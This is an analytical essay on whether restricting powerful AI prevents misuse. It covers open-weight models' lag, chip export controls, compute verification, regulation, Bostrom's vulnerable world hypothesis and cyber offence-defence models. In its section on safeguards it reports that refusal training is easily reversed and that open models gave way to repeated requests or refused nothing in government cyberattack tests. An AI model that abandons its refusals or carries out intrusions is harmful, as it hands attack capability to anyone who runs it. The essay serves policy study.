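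Access can also spread without the weights leaving the company. A customer who has passed the company's checks can sell access to their account to people who would have failed. The company can close the account once it notices, so resale is easier to reverse than theft or publication of the weights. However, if the buyers have used the model's answers to train their own model, a technique called distillation, they still have that model after the account is closed.

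Whether a group can develop powerful AI independently depends partly on what it costs. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how many calculations went into training some of the models. The table also gives a rough estimate of the hardware required, assuming 90 days of training on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which is typical of Nvidia's H100.

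| Model | Released | Score | Training operations | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | 225 MW |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | 30 MW |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 2.6 MW |

Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored about as well as GPT-5 and Grok 4. It used an eleventh of the computing estimated for GPT-5 and less than an eightieth of that estimated for Grok 4. Epoch AI labels the estimates for the two American models speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap. A later developer also benefits from methods that others discovered. Even so, the comparison suggests that the computing needed to reach a given level can fall very quickly.

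Building one of the best AI models still takes a skilled team and well over a thousand advanced chips, so the number of organisations that can do it is much closer to 5 than to 500. But as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights, that model's capabilities become widely attainable.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement. It takes the best open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

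Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for skill at attacking computer systems. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only that skill.

| Source | Ability measured | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
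| AISI | Cyberattack | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Part of the variation comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the average gap would be six months instead of four. The gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so the gap to the best existing systems is greater than any of these figures.

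A gap of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested an earlier open model, Kimi K3, on cyberattack tasks. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release.

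Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on the institute's new simulated networks. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). These numbers are too small to rank the two models. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two OpenAI models had done so. The networks had no human defenders, so the test does not establish what either model could do against a well-protected company.

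### Do safeguards survive publication?

Safeguards that run on the developer's own computers, such as monitors and filters, don't apply when users run the model themselves. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI concluded in July that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Its testers rarely needed to do so, because the models seldom refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but gave way when they repeated the request a few times, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the December tests.

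Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so users have less to unlock, but a determined user may be able to supply it later. AISI thinks that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety. Governments should therefore assume that a published model will do anything it is capable of for anyone who can run it. Some users will still lack the skill or the hardware, but hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of the best AI within a year or less.

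### Where can governments and companies restrict access?

Restriction works best where a few organisations control something that everyone else needs. Advanced AI chips are the clearest case, because few companies can design or manufacture them. Large data centres are hard to hide, since one that draws 225 megawatts uses as much electricity as a city and needs its own grid connection. There are few enough leading developers for a government to inspect each of them.

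Screening users is different because there are so many of them. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, or 7,000 people, means to cause serious harm. A screening system that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 6,300 dangerous users and about 7 million innocent ones. A company that banned everyone flagged would lose a great many honest customers.

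Tiered access avoids much of this problem. The public gets a model without the most dangerous abilities, and only customers who pass a closer check get those abilities. Anthropic restricts Mythos this way, and Martin reports that in December it also decided to block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Such limits protect the public only while no comparable model is available without them.

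### Chip export controls and smuggling

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to limit what Chinese developers and the country's military can build. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

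Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly diverted chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the case, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. In late 2023 the United States blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider within four days. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

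Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. The affiliate could still buy chips because the rules did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew or how many chips reached China.

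On 16 November the US government began requiring licences for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rules bar Chinese customers from renting large numbers of the chips they are not allowed to buy. By renting chips in a foreign data centre, a developer can train a model without importing any into China. The Council's Chris McGuire expected Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year, including a ban on exporting certain chipmaking machines to China.

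It is uncertain whether Kimi's success shows that chip controls don't work, as people often argue, because nobody outside the companies knows how many restricted chips Chinese developers have bought, rented or smuggled. Tighter controls might have held these developers back if they trained their best models on such chips, but if they didn't, the controls restricted something they could do without. Either way, chip controls don't stop an individual from misusing a model that is already public, and each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42 to run.

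### Verifying limits on computing

A country can impose export controls on its own products, but an international agreement to limit the training of powerful AI would need a way for each government to check that the others were complying. Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part method for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. Chips in data centres occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on.
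2. Developers keep records of each training run that are detailed enough for inspectors to repeat parts of it and confirm that it produced the model with those fingerprints.
3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the chips on the register had been used in a forbidden run and each kept an accurate record, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a sample drawn from the register would miss any chip that isn't on it. The Megaspeed affair is therefore bad news for verification as well as for export controls, because officials lost track of chips even though a single company had designed them all.

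A second difficulty is that training a model of a given ability takes less and less computing. A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4, but Kimi K2.5 used only about a seventeenth of that limit. To keep covering models of the same ability, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and they would then need to watch far more data centres, including many that do ordinary scientific or commercial work. A cluster of 1,900 chips fits in one building and draws about as much power as a medium-sized factory. Limits on computing are therefore better suited to slowing the most advanced models, which still need enormous data centres, than to stopping others from reproducing last year's models. They also have no effect on models whose weights people have already downloaded.

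### Binding and voluntary rules

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

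The Act's strictest duties for such models apply to those that pose "systemic risk." As adopted in 2024, it presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below that threshold, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. Even if the Commission keeps a company from offering a model in Europe, it can't remove copies from people's computers.

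The American commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may find weaknesses that a company has overlooked, and public deadlines make inaction embarrassing. But a company that misses a voluntary deadline breaks no law, and the six companies include no Chinese developers of leading open models. An earlier White House scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

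Companies' own safety plans are voluntary too. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, and noted that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn any of these practices into law. They add that legislators are slowed by having to choose between acting early, which may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for firm evidence, which may leave people unprotected.

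The American government can nevertheless compel a company when it chooses to. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, describes the controls as "unprecedented". The order was possible because the models were closed. No government could have done the same to an open-weight model, because copies would already have been on other people's machines.

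### Does competition defeat regulation?

A common objection to all these rules is that competition will undo them. A company that spends months on safety tests loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies falls behind its rivals. Huang used a version of this argument at the hearing, where he told senators that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

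Binding rules are the standard answer to this problem within one jurisdiction. Suppose a company gains g by skipping a test, and regulators catch it with probability q and fine it F. If only money matters, the company runs the test when the expected fine, qF, is greater than g. A law that achieves this for every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest European fine would be €1.5 billion. With a one-in-two chance of being caught, that fine would deter the company only from gains below €750 million. Being first with a new model could be worth more than that, so the power to exclude a model from the market may matter more than the fine. Voluntary commitments carry no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation, and are the most exposed to competition.

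The objection is stronger between countries, because nobody can fine a government, but even there it is often overstated. The United States withdrew two of its own best models in June and restricted a profitable export in November, both in the middle of the race. Rivalry with China was a motive for the chip controls, so competition sometimes produces regulation, though it favours rules that burden a rival over rules that burden one's own companies. A leader three months ahead of its nearest competitor can also spend two months on a safety review without losing its place, though it could not if the gap were two weeks.

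Competition does more damage when it leads developers to release models openly. A developer that is behind can win users by giving away what the leader sells, so it has a commercial reason to publish its weights. If even one developer does this, the capability becomes available to everyone, whatever the others decide. A rule against publishing dangerous models would therefore have to apply in every country with a capable developer, and no such rule existed at the end of 2026.

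### Delay and prevention

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. By 4 November, anyone in the world could download a model that performed about as well on AISI's simulated networks. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore delayed worldwide access to that level of skill by about five months.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Whether five months is enough depends on how fast defenders can act. If they need one month to repair a software flaw, they can finish before an open model can exploit it, and for that flaw the delay works as well as prevention. A hospital that needs three years to replace old equipment remains exposed for most of that time. If no defence exists against a capability, delay only postpones the danger, though it may still be worthwhile if people use the time to develop one.

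The danger can grow even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same, because both keep improving. AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held since July, while open models had become better at attacking computer systems. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models are likely to catch up during 2027 with the closed models of late 2026.

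To keep a dangerous capability out of harmful hands, restrictions must hold for as long as it remains dangerous. If 20 groups have the capability and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a dangerous release, the chance of avoiding one is 98 per cent in the first year but only 67 per cent over twenty years. Cheaper training would lower those odds by allowing more groups to develop the capability. Lasting prevention is most likely for systems that remain very expensive to build and that no developer has published.

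## Why might harmful uses outweigh beneficial ones?

If restrictions usually delay the spread of powerful AI without preventing it, a very large number of people will eventually be able to use it, and a few of them will want to do serious harm. Pessimists argue that those few could destroy more than everyone else creates. Their argument has five premises:

1. Destroying things takes less effort than protecting them.
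2. Access to powerful technology spreads until very many people have it.
3. Some of those people want to cause mass harm.
4. One successful attack can cancel the benefits of a vast number of harmless uses.
5. Defences arrive too late to stop the first successful attack.

All of these claims are empirical except the claim that one attack can cancel many benefits, which is partly a value judgement. Researchers can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but they can't measure whether curing ten million people makes up for killing ten million others.

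The premises also contain no numbers. All five could be true of a technology with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and few people would give up a useful technology to avoid a risk that small. To reach the conclusion, pessimists need estimates of how many people would attack and how likely they are to succeed.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the technology, and software and biology may well differ. People who think destruction is easier usually argue that an attacker needs only one gap, while a defender has to close them all. If a building has 100 doors and the guards lock each one with 99 per cent reliability, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is open (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But the defender has the advantage if the attacker has to get through several doors in a row. Someone with an even chance at each of five doors gets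 through them all only 3 per cent of the time.

### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that mass destruction requires both ability and motive, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, though none of them used a contagious disease. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

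Amodei fears that AI will break this link by guiding an ordinary person through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer. The danger would grow even if nobody became more malicious, because AI would give skill to people who already have the motive. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. He writes that a large number of people may want to cause mass harm, but does not estimate how many.

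### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the most general version of the argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care. If it draws one, it can't put the ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

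Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

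Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, thousands of excluded researchers would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The authorities could have confiscated glass and batteries, but could not have found them all. In the more optimistic of Bostrom's two endings, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

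Nuclear bombs happen to be difficult to build because of their physics, and nobody knew that in advance. The thought experiment shows that a destructive technology could conceivably be easy to build, though not that such a technology exists, and that secrecy would be a poor defence against it.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

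- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

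He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not doomed, because people could change the default condition.

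Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons |
| 2a | Powerful actors have incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
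| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Misuse is deliberate harm, so it covers Type 1 and much of Type 2a. It excludes harm that nobody intends, such as the warming caused by driving cars, and Type 0 disasters, which are accidents. Such accidents are easy to imagine because experts do miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Unintended harms support the vulnerable world hypothesis but do little to show that misuse will outweigh the benefits of technology.

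A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, because devastating civilisation would take hundreds of separate attacks. If it is a disease that can kill billions from a single release, only one group has to succeed, and he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. This is why arguments about misuse often focus on biology.

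### Policing, world government and their dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, one of which is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping it altogether is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, but he supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Even a short delay can help if a defence arrives in the meantime.

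Another is to change people's motives, but he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If each could kill a million people, it would take about 1,200, but if each could kill a billion, two would be enough. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if it brings them below the number needed to devastate civilisation. If that threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of four orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers (a drop of 0.3 orders of magnitude) has about a 7.5 per cent chance of doing so.

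The remaining two remedies are extremely effective policing within states and strong global government. Bostrom describes one form this policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global government would deal with states that refused to police their citizens or that had reasons to strike first.

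He acknowledges that both remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave unpopular minorities nowhere to hide, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not decide whether the protection is worth these risks. But he doubts that people can safely wait to act until they see a threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a new scientific result into a weapon.

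The remedy for misuse by individuals could also make misuse by governments easier. A state with a working Panopticon would already have much of the equipment it needed to repress its people. Amodei thinks people should probably worry more about powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power than about small groups using it for destruction. An autocrat today needs people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse, but an autocrat using AI would not face that limit.

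### Hanson's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a draft of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) questions whether the danger from small groups is growing. He has not seen a data series showing that guns, germs, poisons or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often warn of this. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. On an index of theoretical lethality, Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal per dollar.

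These observations are evidence against the claim that the danger has been rising steadily. They are weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball would cause a sudden jump in danger. Deaths per bomb up to 1944, for example, would have been a poor guide to deaths per bomb in 1945. Lethality per dollar can also mislead. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that someone who steals a nuclear weapon doesn't pay to build it, and likewise someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay to train it.

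Hanson's other objections concern the remedies. He fears that basing policy on extreme and very unlikely scenarios makes for bad policy. Some of these scenarios favour more government and others less, and they are hard to weigh against each other. He adds that Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong government and should look equally hard for new disadvantages. These objections are a good reason not to build the Panopticon because of a thought experiment. They do not affect the hypothesis, since a world can be vulnerable even if every remedy would do more harm than the vulnerability itself.

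### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without stronger policing or world government. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes the alternative seriously, and he sees a range of positions between the two.

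Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide by taking oxygen from the gas. Once the inhabitants know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could start a fire that spreads across the sand and consumes everything. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how a world could seem safe to its inhabitants until they understood it better.

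It also argues against the common reassurance that any simple arrangement of matter able to destroy the world would have arisen by accident long ago. Natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, more or less at random. Someone who understands the chemistry can search directly for the dangerous ones.

No ordinary experiment could test the hypothesis, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Many harmless inventions would not rule out a harmful one, and searching for a recipe for ruin to prove that one exists would be reckless. Nielsen notes that the answer also depends on people's surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. So a procedure that would ruin one society might be only a nuisance to another that had prepared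 for it.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern medicine possible, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that understands viruses well enough to stop them would also understand how to make worse ones. Alignment would not remove the danger, because militaries, open-source groups or criminals could build unrestricted versions.

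Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions deal with dangers as they arise, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He expects this to work in the short term, but it depends on problems growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts can be badly wrong about sudden changes. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also grants that someone in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet law and government improved too. He still thinks it would be foolish to assume that they will always improve in time.

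Nielsen also proposes an alternative to the Panopticon, provably beneficial surveillance, but does not offer a design for it. Such surveillance would detect catastrophic threats while strongly guaranteeing people's privacy and liberty, with mathematical proofs where possible. He points out that designers of surveillance have usually served the state and rarely faced outside oversight, so there may be better designs that nobody has tried.

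### A thousand attackers

Even very rare malice could produce a high risk. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a billion people use AI and one in a million of them wants to cause a catastrophe, which makes 1,000 attackers. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent in a year (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095) and 63 per cent in a decade. If safeguards made success ten times less likely, the chance over a decade would fall to about 9.5 per cent.

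The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years under other assumptions, still with a billion users.

| Share of users who want a catastrophe | Yearly success 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

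The result depends only on the product of the number of users, the share who are attackers, and the attackers' chance of success, so a tenfold error in any of the three has the same effect. The number of users is fairly well known and could grow at most about eightfold, since it would then include everyone on Earth. The other two numbers are guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and they determine whether the result is near certainty or one in a thousand. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, but this is his judgement rather than a measured figure. AI and its safeguards mainly affect the chance of success.

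No individual or small group has caused a catastrophe on this scale since 1945. If such catastrophes had occurred at an average of 0.1 a year, the chance of 80 years without one would have been roughly 0.03 per cent, so the actual rate was almost certainly much lower. Anyone who estimates a rate of 0.1 a year for the near future must believe that AI will greatly increase the number of capable attackers or their chances of success.

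To compare the risk with the benefits of AI, we also need to know how many people an attack would kill. At 0.1 attacks a year and ten million deaths per attack, the expected toll is a million deaths a year. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so AI would offset the deaths from attacks if it prevented one death in sixty. But if each attack killed a billion people, the expected toll would be 100 million a year, more than all the deaths that better medicine could prevent.

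The physician John Sotos published a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019), first released as a preprint in 2017. He wanted to estimate how long civilisations with advanced technology last, which affects how many astronomers should expect to find. If E people or groups can end civilisation and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. This gives a median of seven years if 1,000 people or groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, and 700 years if a million each have a 1 in a billion chance.

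Sotos predicts that human civilisation will last a median of decades to centuries, even under optimistic assumptions about people's psychology. This prediction assumes that both numbers stay constant. If defences lowered P quickly enough, civilisation could last indefinitely, just as control of an AI could last indefinitely if the yearly risk of losing it kept halving. Those defences would have to be in use before the attack they were meant to stop.

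### Do attackers succeed independently?

Both calculations assume that attackers succeed or fail independently of one another. This is doubtful, because attackers would depend on the same facts of nature and the same technology.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that amateurs can carry out some recipe for ruin, with each attacker having a 1 in 1,000 chance of success a year, and a 90 per cent chance that no such recipe exists and every attacker fails. The average chance of success is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of catastrophes in a decade is still one. But the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, because catastrophes happen only if the recipe exists, in which case about ten are expected. The standard calculation can therefore greatly overstate the chance of any catastrophe while understating how bad things would be if such a recipe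 existed.

One attack can also change the likelihood of later ones. Bostrom expects the first destruction of a city to give other people the idea. Imitation does not change the chance of a first successful attack, but it makes further attacks more likely, and attackers may also learn from one another's failures. But an early attack that killed relatively few people would probably lead governments to impose controls they had previously rejected, which would reduce the risk of later attacks.

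Attackers may also join forces. If 1,000 lone attackers formed ten groups of 100, they would make far fewer separate attempts, but with more money and skill behind each. A larger group is more likely to include someone who goes to the police.

### Why there may be few successful attacks

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though people rarely raise it, is that bad actors may not want to use the abilities AI gives them. A biological attack could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people. It doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and few disturbed people would have the patience for months of work. If such reasons cut the share of willing attackers from one in a million to one in 100 million, the ten-year risk in the table falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Amodei still calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some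 terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that some groups do seek mass death, but also that they can fall far short of it even with money, scientists and a large stock of poison. Nielsen reports that the cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise, and that its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian he quotes, the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The case is less reassuring about a contagious disease, which, unlike sarin, spreads from person to person and so needs only one effective release.

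Much of the difficulty of an attack lies in physical work, such as obtaining materials and making equipment function. Suppose an attack has four steps and an unaided amateur has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, or 1 in 10,000 overall. An AI that guaranteed success at two of the steps would raise the overall chance to 1 in 100, and raising it further would require help with the other two. Even at 1 in 100, about ten of a thousand attackers would be expected to succeed. These figures also assume a single try at each step. With ten tries, a 10 per cent chance becomes 65 per cent. An AI that helps people find out why an experiment failed could therefore be more dangerous than one that only supplies facts.

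Everyone who wants to prevent attacks can use the same AI. If one user in a thousand worked on medicine, policing or security, a billion users would include a million defenders, or 1,000 for every attacker in the example. How much this advantage helps depends on timing. Amodei expects attackers to keep an edge in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment very quickly. Some of the defences he lists, such as better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, could avoid part of this problem. If people put them in place beforehand, they can block many different threats without anyone first identifying which one has arrived, like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example.

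## Does AI help cyberattackers more than defenders?

Amodei expects attackers to keep an edge in biology. Computer security is different because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw to break in, but a defender who finds it first can repair it. An AI that is good at finding flaws helps both sides, so whether it favors attackers depends on which side gains more.

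### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance can be described as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender has spent. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, though people often treat it as fixed, so overcoming defences worth $2 million may not take $6 million. In the paper's models of land invasions and of attacks on software, equal increases in investment help the attacker at first and the defender later.

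In an invasion, a defender with few troops leaves gaps, and the attacker can concentrate its forces on one of them. If both armies grow, the attacker at first sends a larger force through the gap. But because the border has a fixed length, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold all of it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

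A zero day is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them at random. The attacker can then expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero days. With ten flaws, that is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. When both sides find few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders' searches therefore barely hinder attackers. In this model, his claim holds when both sides find few of the flaws but not when they find many.

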